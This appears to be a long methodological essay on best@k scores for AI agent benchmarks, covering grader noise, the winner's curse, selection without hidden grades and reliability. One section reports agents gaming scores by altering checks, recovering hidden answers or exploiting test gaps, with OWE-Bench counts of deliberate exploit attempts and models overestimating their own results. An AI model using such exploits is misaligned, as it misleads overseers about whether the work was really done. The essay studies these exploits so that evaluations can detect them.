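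For a claim about the benchmark's own tasks, only the noise from the runs matters. An evaluator with at least 2k attempts per task can estimate this noise by randomly splitting them into two groups of k and taking the highest score in each. If the two highest scores on a task differ by d, the standard error of the benchmark average is roughly √(Σd²) / (2M), where the sum is over all M tasks. This slightly overstates the error of an estimate that uses every possible set of k attempts. With only k attempts, each task has a single maximum, so the evaluator can't estimate the noise this way.

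When two agents attempt the same tasks, it is best to subtract one agent's best@k from the other's on each task and calculate the standard error from these differences. A hard task tends to lower both scores, and the subtraction removes this shared effect. The method still assumes that the tasks are independent. Ten variants of the same problem provide less evidence than ten unrelated problems.

### Taking the best before or after averaging

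Best@k takes the best attempt at each task first and averages over tasks second. Reversing the order gives a different number. Suppose an agent works through two tasks twice:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Run 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Best | 0.9 | 0.8 | |

Taking the best attempt at each task gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, while choosing the better of the two complete runs gives 0.55. The second method can never give a higher score than the first.

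Another weakness of the figure for complete runs is that it depends on how attempts are grouped into runs, which is arbitrary if the attempts at different tasks are unrelated. Swapping the two attempts at task 2 gives runs that average 0.85 and 0.25, so the best complete run now scores 0.85, although the agent's four results are unchanged.

With many tasks, good and bad luck mostly cancel within each run, so the best complete run usually scores only a little above the average one. *OptiCom* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports best-run scores for a system in which a language model improves a solution step by step, with five runs on each of 32 benchmarks. If a benchmark contains several separate tasks, the paper averages the task scores within each run and reports the best of the five averages. On 172 problems from FrontierCS, the system's best run scored 0.693 and its average run scored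 0.683. Taking the best of five for each problem would have given at least 0.693 and probably more, so this figure isn't comparable with a best@5 calculated task by task.

Choosing a complete run makes sense when a user has to use the same run's output for every task. For example, if each run trains a model and the tasks test that model, the user has to pick one model and can't combine one model's score on task 1 with another's score on task 2. If the agent handles each task separately, the user can pick a different run for each task, and best@k is the right figure.

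The same mistake can happen within a task if an evaluator combines the best parts of several attempts. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI officially scores two attempts this way. Each puzzle has one or more test grids, and a grid counts as solved if either attempt gets it right. A puzzle with two grids can therefore get full credit when each attempt solves only one of them. *ARCMEMO* (Ho, Si and colleagues, 2025) also reports a stricter score that counts a puzzle only if a single attempt solves every grid. OpenAI's model o4-mini scored 55.17 under the official rule and 54.67 under the strict one. Combining attempts explains only part of this half-point gap, because the official rule also gives partial credit, which makes the scores differ by a third of a point even with a single attempt. The effect is small here because most ARC-AGI puzzles have only one test grid.

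Rubrics leave much more room for this error. Take a rubric with three criteria weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One attempt meets only the first criterion, and another meets only the other two, so both score 0.5. Their best score is 0.5, but counting each criterion as met if either attempt meets it gives a perfect 1. To avoid this, an evaluator should calculate each attempt's total score before taking the maximum. If users would merge the two results, someone should merge them and have the grader score the merged version, since parts that work separately may not work together.

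## Grader errors and gamed scores in the best result

Best@k is computed as if every score were correct, but graders score some attempts too high and others too low. These errors mostly cancel out in a mean score. Taking the maximum, however, tends to select an attempt that the grader scored too high, and it can also select one that got its score by exploiting the grader.

### Why the winner's score is too high

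In a simple model, each score is the attempt's true quality plus a grading error. The errors are independent of each other and of quality, and they follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. If eight attempts are equally good, the errors alone decide which one scores highest. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is on average about 0.07 too high. Repeated attempts therefore seem to improve the result by about 0.07, even though no attempt was better than the first.

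When attempts differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose quality also follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The variances of quality and grading error add up to 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.0125, so the scores have a standard deviation of 0.112, and the best of eight attempts scores 0.159 above the mean on average. Quality accounts for 0.01 of the 0.0125, or 80% of the variance, a share known as the reliability of the scores. The winner's true quality is therefore 80% of 0.159, or 0.127, above the mean on average, and the other 0.032 is grading error.

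Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the general formula:

overstatement = σ × √(1 − λ) × mₖ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error, λ is the reliability and mₖ is the expected highest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. If all attempts are equally good, λ is 0. The table applies the formula to the second example. Every figure except the overstatement is relative to the agent's mean quality.

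| k | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overstatement | True best@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.056 |
| 4 | 0.115 | 0.092 | 0.023 | 0.103 |
| 8 | 0.159 | 0.127 | 0.032 | 0.142 |
| 16 | 0.197 | 0.158 | 0.039 | 0.177 |

The last column shows what a perfect grader would find. At k = 8, noise makes the winner look 0.032 better than it is and also leads the grader to pick an attempt that is 0.015 worse than the true best. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, treats these as separate problems because picking a worse option matters to someone who has to choose, even if nobody reports the inflated score.

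Like the bias from drawing with replacement, the overstatement doesn't average out over tasks or cancel when agents are compared. With the same grader and eight attempts, the score is 0.071 too high for an agent whose attempts are all equally good and 0.032 too high for the more variable agent in the table. Grading noise therefore gives the consistent agent an undeserved advantage of about 0.04.

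The normal distribution is a convenient assumption, but the result doesn't depend heavily on it. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) cites limits on how much errors can overstate the winner. Under these limits, eight independent errors with the same distribution and a standard deviation of 0.05 can't overstate it by more than 0.09, whatever the distribution's shape. If the errors can depend on each other, the limit is 0.13. An error that raises all eight scores equally doesn't change which attempt wins, but it raises the mean and the best score by the same amount.

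Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse (Smith and Winkler, 2006). If someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, it will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. The expected shortfall shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. This still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. They recommend Bayesian methods, which pull a high estimate back towards what was expected beforehand. In the example above, this means multiplying the winner's lead by 0.8.

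### How much graders vary

Language-model judges often give different verdicts when they grade the same output more than once. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 0.8 is a common threshold for good agreement. When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79, depending on the judge. When they chose the better of two conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. The most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in 61.3% of these comparisons.

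Turning off random sampling makes a judge more repeatable but not more accurate. On the summaries, the best judge agreed with human labels 79.4% of the time in a single run with sampling and 79.2% without it (both figures give equal weight to the two classes). The majority verdict of three runs did slightly better, at 80.6%. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures repeatability separately from agreement with human ratings, because a judge can give the same wrong score every time.

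Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, shows how grader errors can affect the choice of the best result. A model converted images of tables into code and then revised each result seven times, while a judge scored every version from 0 to 100. Even at temperature 0, three gradings of the same version matched exactly in only 68.6% of cases. Kim also compared each version with the correct table. On a set of financial tables, the true best of the eight versions was on average 0.019 better than the first, on a scale from 0 to 1. The version with the judge's highest score was 0.006 to 0.018 worse than the first, depending on how Kim broke ties. On a second set of documents, the judge's choice achieved 20% to 28% of the possible gain. The versions were successive revisions, so this isn't strictly best@8, but the same problem can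 occur when a judge scores independent attempts.

Judges also tend to give high scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), ten ratings of each response varied and clustered near the top of the scale, where a small change can reorder the responses. Averages vary less. In the German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* (2026), one judge graded 200 answers per task ten times, and the 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. That is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but similar to the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. Best@k is more exposed to this noise because it can depend on a single score for each task.

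Clearer rubrics can help judges agree. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had three judges from different companies grade 92 runs in which agents turned design files into working web pages. With eight rubrics written by a language model, the average agreement between pairs of judges was κ = 0.46 (Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance). With four rubrics written by experienced engineers, it was 0.60 on the same runs. The engineers tied each score to events that a judge could verify in the record, such as whether the agent created a file of colours and fonts before it built any components. Some of the improvement may come from using fewer rubrics.

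Judges can agree with each other and still pick the wrong run. The judges and a human expert broadly agreed on which agents were better, but their agreement on individual runs was only 0.06 to 0.08, barely above chance. A mean score can still be useful when judges get only the broad pattern right. But the best attempt is a single run, and the expert might well have chosen a different one.

Programs can be noisy graders too. Cole and colleagues report that differences between scores on their concrete-building task have a standard deviation of 0.045 from grading noise, which corresponds to an error of about 0.03 in each score. The grader for their memory-layout task is exact.

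### Noise in measured best results

In a preplanned analysis, Cole and colleagues tested how much of an apparent best result was noise. They graded every version the agent had submitted in 576 runs on the concrete and memory-layout tasks, along with snapshots at 25%, 50% and 75% of each run's time. Choosing each run's best version in hindsight gave a score 0.028 higher than the final version's. About half of that gain was grading noise on the concrete task. Taking the maximum of several independent attempts favours generous grading in the same way as choosing among versions from one run.

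The choice of test cases adds another kind of error, because a building design procedure may happen to suit the ten hidden buildings better than others like them. To check for this, Cole and colleagues regraded attempts on 16 new buildings. They found that a single hidden grading was a poorer guide to quality than the development cases, which the agents could see. The attempts with the highest original hidden scores scored 0.030 lower on the new buildings than the attempts with the highest development scores.

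The inflation can be much larger when a small test set is used repeatedly. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 other questions, depending on the model and task. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. They found the same problem in GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer. On school mathematics problems, one program improved by 6.2 points on GEPA's 16 validation questions but was actually 0.9 points worse. Each round in these experiments builds on the last winner, so the figures don't carry over directly to independent attempts.

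### When the best score comes from an exploit

An agent can also raise its score without doing the intended work, for example by altering the checks, recovering hidden answers or exploiting a gap between the task and its tests. Each extra attempt gives it another chance to do this, and a successful exploit often gets a very high score. In the earlier comparison, agent C scored 0.50 on 99% of its attempts and 1 on the rest. If all the perfect scores came from exploits, they would add only 0.005 to its mean but 0.317 to its best@100. An evaluator can't determine from the scores alone whether a rare perfect result came from doing the intended work or from an exploit.

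Cole and colleagues used language models to search all 2,912 OWE-Bench trials for exploits, and people checked each finding. They counted only trials in which the agent's commands showed a deliberate attempt, even if it failed or the agent later reversed it, and found 38 (1.3%). At that rate, if exploits were spread evenly, eight trials would have a 10% chance of including one, and a hundred would have a 73% chance. But exploits clustered, and the model with the highest rate, Gemini 4 Argon, made seven of its 11 exploit attempts on the same task.

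Only eight of the trials with exploits scored above zero, and Cole and colleagues changed those scores to zero. No model's mean fell by more than 0.13 points, and no ranks changed. A model's best-of-eight score could have fallen by up to eight times as much, or about one point, because it counts each task's highest score in full, while the mean gives each trial a weight of one-eighth.

The low success rate is due in large part to the benchmark's design. A separate program grades the submission with its own clean copy of the checking code, so none of the attempts to tamper with the grader raised a score. Before accepting a task, the developers also told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the work, and sometimes gave them the grader's source code. A benchmark without these precautions could have many more successful exploits, so its best@k scores would need more checking.

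### Grading the winner again

The simplest remedy for grading noise is to grade the winning attempt a second time and report only the new score. The first score's error is probably positive because that score decided which attempt won, whereas the second score's error averages zero. In the example with eight attempts, the reported lead would fall on average from 0.159 to 0.127, the winner's true quality.

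The evaluator has to report the new score even if it is disappointing. Regrading the top three attempts and reporting the highest new score brings back some of the bias, because it takes a maximum again.

When n is larger than k, several attempts contribute to the estimate. The evaluator can sort the attempts by their first scores and apply the usual weights to their second scores. In the five-score example with k = 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the attempts that first scored 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. If these attempts score 0.80, 0.62 and 0.32 the second time, the corrected best@3 is 0.48 + 0.186 + 0.032 ≈ 0.70, down from 0.75.

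The second grading must be able to make different errors from the first. Rerunning an exact grading program on the same test cases will reproduce the first score, so the evaluator needs new cases, such as new buildings or test flights. A language-model judge that overrates long reports will probably overrate the winning report again, so a different judge or a human expert is a better choice.

Regrading removes the average bias but leaves noise in individual results. Hu and Tang rescored their starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions, using about a tenth of the resources of the original search. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which was still as large as a typical gain. The noise matters less over a whole benchmark, because an error of 0.05 on each regraded winner shrinks to about 0.01 in an average over 26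 tasks.

An evaluator who can't regrade can shrink the winner's lead by the estimated reliability, as Smith and Winkler's approach suggests. Hu and Tang tried a version of this that removed most of the overstatement on average. Results for particular models and tasks were still off by as much as 8.5 points, because the method can't detect an error that all candidates share.

### Averaging several gradings before choosing

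Grading every attempt several times can improve the choice of winner, which regrading only the winner can't do. Averaging four independent gradings halves the error from 0.05 to 0.025. With eight attempts, this reduces the overstatement from 0.032 to 0.009 and raises the winner's true quality from 0.127 to 0.138 above the mean, close to the 0.142 a perfect grader would achieve. However, it takes 32 gradings, whereas grading each attempt once and then regrading the winner once takes nine. If gradings are expensive and the main goal is to avoid overstating the score, regrading the winner is better.

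Averaging also can't remove preferences that the graders share. Arbuzov calculates that when judges score 20 equally good models, ten judges with unrelated tastes overstate the winner's score by 68% less than one judge does. If their tastes have a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is only 49%, and adding more such judges could never raise it above 57%. The same formula applies to attempts by one agent. Judges from several model families should help, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

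### Inspecting the top runs

Regrading doesn't reliably catch exploits, because the tests may still have the same gap, so someone needs to read the full record of every run that determines a reported best score. If that run used an exploit, the next-highest attempt replaces it and needs the same inspection. For long runs, language models can read the records first and pass suspicious ones to people, as in OWE-Bench. Reading a random sample of the other runs as well gives an idea of how often exploits occur, which can't be judged from the winners alone.

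Cole and colleagues say that finding no exploit when inspecting a model's runs doesn't prove there were none. Some trials are also hard to classify. Ten of the 38 they counted reused public example designs, which they call the least clear-cut kind, and they left out another 11 borderline trials.

For this reason, evaluators should decide before seeing any scores what counts as an exploit and how to treat runs that use one. Otherwise they may be stricter with a surprising result than with a welcome one. Like an invalid submission, a run that uses an exploit should stay in the set with a score of zero. PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train language models, has a milder rule and gives a flagged run the score of the model the agent started with. Under either rule, if evaluators publish the original scores of flagged runs, readers who define exploits differently can recalculate best@k.

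## Choosing the best attempt without the hidden grade

Even with an accurate grader and no exploits, best@k assumes that someone picks the winning attempt by its final grade, which is called oracle selection. A user with eight versions of a program and no hidden tests can't do this. They have to choose using visible tests, a language-model judge, the agent's own estimate of its work, or their own inspection of each result. An attempt chosen this way usually scores between the mean and best@k, though a misleading selector can do worse than a random pick.

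### The share recovered

The share recovered is the part of the possible gain that a selector achieves:

share recovered = (chosen − mean) / (best − mean)

All three numbers are final grades. In the five-score example, the mean is 0.42 and the best score is 0.90, so a perfect choice would gain 0.48 over the mean. A selector that picks the 0.60 attempt gains 0.18, or 37.5% of that. A selector that picks the 0.30 attempt falls 0.12 below the mean, so its share is −25%.

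For k below n, the attempts are weighted in the same way as regraded attempts, but the selector's score sets the order instead of a first grading. Suppose visible tests rank the 0.60 attempt highest, then the 0.90 and then the 0.30. With k = 3, the selected score is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66. Best@3 is 0.75, so the share is 0.24 / 0.33, or 73%. The share is higher than for k = 5 because the selector picks the best attempt in seven of the ten possible sets of three, but not from the full set of five.

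For a whole benchmark, averaging the three scores over tasks before dividing is safer. A single task's share is a ratio of two tiny numbers when all attempts score nearly the same, and it is undefined when they score exactly the same.

Some papers use the name "Best@k" for the selected score. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), Best@k is the success rate of the attempts that a trained model picks, and Pass@k is its upper limit. *R2E-Gym* (2025) uses the name the same way. Readers who mistake these figures for oracle results will underestimate how well the agents can do.

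### What development scores recovered in OWE-Bench

Taking the best of eight attempts added 13.7 to 18.3 points to the scores of the seven strongest models in OWE-Bench. Cole and colleagues tested how much of this kind of gain is possible without using the hidden grade to choose the attempt. On 21 of the 26 tasks, they could give each final result a development score by applying the hidden grader's formula to the cases the agent had been able to see. For each model and task, they picked the attempt with the highest development score and looked up its hidden score.

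| Domain | Random attempt | Chosen by development score | Best of eight | Share recovered | Development score minus hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical engineering | 26.2 | 36.6 | 40.7 | 71% | 13.0 |
| Machine learning | 30.1 | 36.9 | 39.7 | 71% | 15.2 |
| Scientific computing | 13.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 | 48% | 22.4 |
| Software engineering | 27.6 | 32.5 | 42.3 | 34% | 20.1 |
| All 21 tasks | 25.8 | 32.2 | 38.0 | 52% | 17.6 |

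Overall, choosing by development score gained 6.4 points over a random attempt (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 7.6). It beat a random attempt in 215 of the 294 combinations of model and task and did worse in 44. It recovered between 52% and 57% of the possible gain for every k from 2 to 8. It also recovered 55% in 24 new sets of eight runs on the concrete and memory-layout tasks.

Because the highest hidden score includes some grading luck, these shares are probably a little too low.

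An agent's forecast of its own score can also help in choosing an attempt. After each run, Cole and colleagues gave the same model the task instructions and the log of the run and asked it to forecast the hidden score. Choosing by forecast recovered 41% of the possible gain, compared with 50% for development scores on the same attempts. The forecasts were reasonably useful for choosing even though they were 21 points too high on average and all fourteen models overestimated their scores.

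### When the development score misleads

Development scores were also too high, exceeding hidden scores by 18 points on average. In the aircraft task they were 13 points too high, but choosing by them still recovered 83% of the gain, because designs that did better on the practice flights mostly did better on the hidden flights too.

However, large gaps usually did affect the ranking. Across the 21 tasks, the rank correlation between gap size and the share recovered was −0.81. On chess puzzles and two GPU kernel tasks, the gap was at most 0.1 points and the share was at least 99%. On a task that involved filling in missing parts of satellite images, where the hidden cases came from other regions, the gap was 70 points and the share was 9%. On a task that involved detecting faults in machine bearings, every attempt had a perfect development score, so the scores could not be used to choose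 between attempts.

Software tasks had a different problem. Of 896 attempts, 134 passed every visible check and then scored zero on the hidden workloads. Cole and colleagues read one model's failed attempts on each of the seven tasks where choosing by development score worked worst. On five of those tasks, the main failure was that the agent had not tested its work on anything like the hidden cases. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol was supposed to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of the programming language Python. It built shortcuts for individual practice programs and measured its progress only on those.

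When agents had an extra hour and were told to validate every change on the visible cases, their hidden scores were no better than with a neutral instruction.

How well a selector works can also depend on the agent. Gemini 4 Argon's development scores were 35 points above its hidden scores, about twice the typical gap for the other models. On the three tasks that involve reconstructing machine parts, its attempt with the best development score was no better than a random one, so the 52% average is a poor forecast for Argon on such work. An evaluator should test a selector with the agent that people will use.

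### Why more attempts don't fix a weak test

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) explains why false positives (wrong answers that pass a test) are so damaging in pass-or-fail tasks. It studies agents that keep trying until an answer passes. With unlimited attempts, some answer will eventually pass. The chance that it is correct can't exceed the share of passing answers that are correct, and extra attempts don't change that share.

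Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a selector that picks at random among the answers that pass. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the chance that a correct answer passes and f the chance that a wrong one does. An attempt is correct and passes with probability a = τp, and it passes at all with probability s = a + f(1 − p). After N attempts,

chance of submitting a correct answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

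The second factor is the chance that anything passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the ceiling. Suppose a test passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones:

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Attempts | At least one is correct | Submitted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 94% | 77% |
| 30% | 100 | 100% | 79% |
| 5% | 8 | 34% | 23% |
| 5% | 100 | 99% | 32% |

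The same test is much less useful on the harder task, because wrong answers far outnumber correct ones and supply most of the passes.

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real code. For two sets of short programming problems, they selected programs using the standard tests, then checked whether they were correct using more thorough tests. Weaker models produced more false positives, which are programs that passed the standard tests but failed the thorough ones. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. They then gave each correct submission 1 point and subtracted a penalty for each false positive. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and with a heavy penalty it could be zero.

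Open-ended tasks usually require ranking instead, where the selector submits the attempt it scores highest. Iyengar shows that with more attempts, the chance of success approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest selector scores. Success therefore depends on how reliable the selector is at the top of its scale. If overfitted or exploitative attempts tend to get the highest scores, running more attempts can make the chosen result worse even while best@k rises.

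A vote among several judges doesn't always help either. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote lowers the ceiling when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Suppose a vote raises the acceptance rate from 80% to 88% for correct answers and from 30% to 36% for wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, the ceiling falls from 73% to 71%. The majority vote met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

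### Comparing selectors on the same attempts

The quality of the selector matters as much as the number of attempts. In *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, Hu (2026) had a model write five programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and applied several selectors to each set. The table covers 2,888 sets from three rounds. The first program in each set serves as the random attempt.

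| Selector | Problems solved | Share recovered | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 72.3% | 0% | – | – |
| Smaller model from another family | 74.3% | 17% | 175 | 118 |
| Tests written by a model | 75.0% | 23% | 80 | 2 |
| Model from the same family | 75.8% | 30% | 199 | 98 |
| The problem's public tests | 80.5% | 69% | 235 | 0 |
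| Oracle | 84.1% | 100% | 339 | 0 |

The judge from the same family corrected more than half of the recoverable failures, but lost about half of that gain by replacing correct programs with wrong ones. The model-written tests almost never made the result worse, mainly because they seldom changed which program was chosen. They agreed with the official verdict on only 53% of programs, compared with 93% for the public tests.

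Hu recommends measuring the gap between a single attempt and the oracle before working on any selector. On GPQA this gap was only 3 points because most sets contained the same answer five times. Choosing with a language model lowered the result.

Model judges do better on some agent tasks. In *FunDM* (2026), a judge chose among coding agents' runs on 100 tasks, each with at least one passing and one failing run. Random choice would solve 54.9 tasks on average and the judge solved 74, which is a 42% share of the possible gain over random choice. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a model graded its own three attempts at each web-research question and picked one, with a reported share of about 70%. The tasks and numbers of attempts differ, so these shares can't be used to rank the judges.

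### Validation scores that aren't comparable

Agents in machine-learning competitions usually hold back part of their training data and submit the model that scores best on it. In an experiment on MLE-bench, choosing by the hidden test score instead would have raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025, *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, cited in Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026, *AIRA2*).

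Part of the problem is that agents score their own work. A lucky split of the data can make a weak model look strong, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues found a bug that gave perfect validation scores regardless of the data. Their system therefore splits the data once, hides the validation answers from the agents and scores every candidate itself. After 24 hours, the submission it chose was about 4 percentile points lower on the human leaderboard than the best one it had produced.

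*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared two ways for the model GLM 5.2 to spend 24 hours on each of 29 MLE-bench tasks. The model either made a series of independent attempts of up to six hours each or worked in one long session that produced several submissions.

| Arrangement | Chosen by validation score | Best by test score | Difference |
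|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| One long session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |

The two arrangements are practically tied when scored by their best submission, but the long session is 5 percentile points ahead when scored by the submission a user would actually have made. A single independent attempt averaged 55.2, so choosing by validation score recovered roughly 57% of the possible gain from independent attempts, close to the OWE-Bench figure.

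Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that selection worked better in the long session because it used one validation split throughout, while each independent attempt made its own. Submissions from one session may also be more alike, in which case a bad choice would lower the score less.

They also gave all independent attempts a common starting solution with a shared validation method. In 12-hour tests, this cut the gap between the best and chosen results from 5.4 to 2.0 points, but only because the best result fell more (from 68.0 to 63.3) than the chosen one (from 62.6 to 61.2). The share recovered can therefore rise even when the chosen result gets worse, so it should be reported with the chosen score.

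### The cost of inspecting results by hand

A person can choose the best result instead of an automatic selector, but reading k results takes time. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, measured how long experts needed to do a task and how long they needed to assess a finished result. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the averages as 404 and 109 minutes. At that rate, assessing four results would take longer than doing the task, and assessing eight would take 14.5 hours, more than twice as long as the task itself.

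An expert can save time by stopping at the first satisfactory draft. Graders rated 39% of GPT-5's drafts better than the expert's own work. If each draft has a 39% chance of being accepted, the expert reviews 2.6 drafts on average and spends about 291 minutes, including the model's writing time, which is 1.39 times as fast as working alone. The real saving is probably smaller, because the calculation assumes that the expert never misjudges a draft and that tasks where the first draft failed are no harder than the others. The accepted draft may also be much worse than the best of eight.

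An automatic selector can also pick a shortlist for the user to inspect. Inspecting only the two attempts with the highest development scores would take 218 minutes instead of 872. To decide how many to inspect, a user can weigh the time for one more inspection against the expected improvement. In the five-score example, a third attempt adds 0.13 to the expected best score and a fourth adds 0.09. If an inspection is worth the time only when it adds more than 0.10, the user should stop at three.

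### Reporting the selected score

An evaluator can measure practical selection on the runs already made for best@k:

1. Before seeing any final grades, choose the selector and a rule for ties. Trying five selectors and reporting the one that happened to work best would inflate the result.
2. Give the selector only what a user would have. If it needs training or tuning, use other tasks.
3. Apply it to the same attempts and the same k as best@k, and look up the final grade of each attempt it picks.
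4. Report the selected score between the mean and best@k, along with the cost of selection.

For coding agents, *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports the average success rate of single runs, a "Practical" rate for the runs picked by a trained selector, and the oracle rate. The equivalent scores for the 21 OWE-Bench tasks are 25.8 for the mean attempt, 32.2 for the attempt selected by development score, and 38.0 for the best of eight. Someone deciding whether to pay for eight attempts should compare the cost with the 6.4 points gained from selection, since gaining the other 5.8 would require a better selector.

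## Why best@k does not measure reliability, and what to report beside it

A reliable agent produces an acceptable result nearly every time it runs. Best@k can't show this, because it rises when an agent's results vary more, and the worst results hardly affect it.

### Equal means, different spreads

Suppose a steady agent scores 0.50 on every attempt, while an erratic one is equally likely to score 0 or 1. Both have a mean of 0.50.

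| k | Steady agent, best@k | Steady agent, worst@k | Erratic agent, best@k | Erratic agent, worst@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The erratic agent scores 0 on all four attempts with probability 1/16, so its best@4 is 15/16, or 0.94. By the same reasoning, its worst@4 is 1/16.

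For two attempts, the link between best@k and spread is exact. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them, and the lower equals their average minus half the gap. If d is the expected gap between two attempts,

best@2 = mean + d/2

worst@2 = mean − d/2

In the five-score example, the gap averages 0.40 over the ten possible pairs, so best@2 is 0.62 and worst@2 is 0.22. If the mean stays the same, a larger gap raises best@2 and lowers worst@2 by the same amount.

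As k grows, best@k also becomes less sensitive to how bad the bad attempts are. The best@3 estimate gives no weight to the two lowest of the five scores. If those attempts had scored 0 instead of 0.10 and 0.20, best@3 would still be 0.75, but the mean would fall from 0.42 to 0.36 and worst@3 from 0.15 to 0.03.

Differences in spread can change a ranking. In OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra ranks second by mean score, but Claude Opus 5.5 ranks second by best of eight, where the two are practically tied. Results from Cole and colleagues show a clearer reversal lower in the table. Kimi K3.1 has a higher mean than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 (13.6 against 12.4 and 11.8), but the lowest best-of-eight score of the three (20.6 against 23.4 and 21.0).

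### Fifteen attempts at research problems

ResearchGym, published in February 2026, shows how far the best attempt can be from the usual one. Garikaparthi and colleagues built its five tasks from papers that won distinctions at research conferences in 2025. They kept each paper's data, scoring scripts and earlier methods, but removed its new method. An agent had to invent its own method and beat the earlier ones.

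The main agent used GPT-5 and ran three times on each task. Each run could take up to 12 hours and use up to $10 of model calls. The score is the agent's result divided by the paper's published result, so 1 means the agent matched the paper's result.

| Task | Mean of 3 | Best of 3 | Runs above the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0 of 3 |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0 of 3 |
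| Matching images with captions | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0 of 3 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1 of 3 |
| Reusing experience in reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0 of 3 |
| **Average or total** | **0.39** | **0.76** | **1 of 15** |

The average best@3 score is almost twice the mean score. On the materials-science task, only one of the three runs produced a valid result, so the mean is about a third of the best score. In continual learning, mean accuracy was 30.75% and the best run reached 80.42%, so the other two runs averaged about 6%.

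Even that best run was worse than the method the agent was given, which reached 86.75%. This is hard to see from the score of 0.94 because the scale starts at zero accuracy, and the supplied method would score about 0.99. On a scale that puts the supplied method at 0 and the published result of 88.01% at 1, the best run would score about −5. The share of runs above the baseline, 1 in 15, better indicates whether the agent made progress.

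The successful run was on the time-series task, where it beat both the published solution and the baseline overall. On one of the task's two measures it scored 0.589, compared with 0.463 for the paper's method. On the other it scored 0.525, below both the paper's 0.602 and the baseline's 0.573. The 1.07 in the table is the average, over the two measures, of the agent's score divided by the paper's. Garikaparthi and colleagues judge the agent's method to be new and complementary to the paper's. They note that in this run the agent kept track of its results, changed one thing at a time and recovered from errors, which it mostly failed to do in other runs.

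Readers need best@3 to see this success and the mean to see how rare it was. With only one success in 15 runs, it is also hard to estimate how often the agent could do it again.

### What varied between the research runs

The runs differed much less in their ideas than in how well the agent carried them out. For continual learning, Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs, including follow-up experiments, and found the same approach in all of them under different names, such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA. The agent added a small set of trainable weights to the model and penalized changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Every method for matching images with captions relied on making the model's predictions more confident, and four of the five time-series methods were variants of one existing technique.

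To test whether the agent was held back by its ideas or its execution, the researchers gave it a short description of the paper's own idea. In continual learning, the run with the hint reached 78.52%, slightly below the best run without it. In the reinforcement-learning task, the agent understood the hint, but its program never generated any of the intended training data, and the result was about 2% of the published one. Resuming the best run on each task with another 12 hours and $10 didn't help either.

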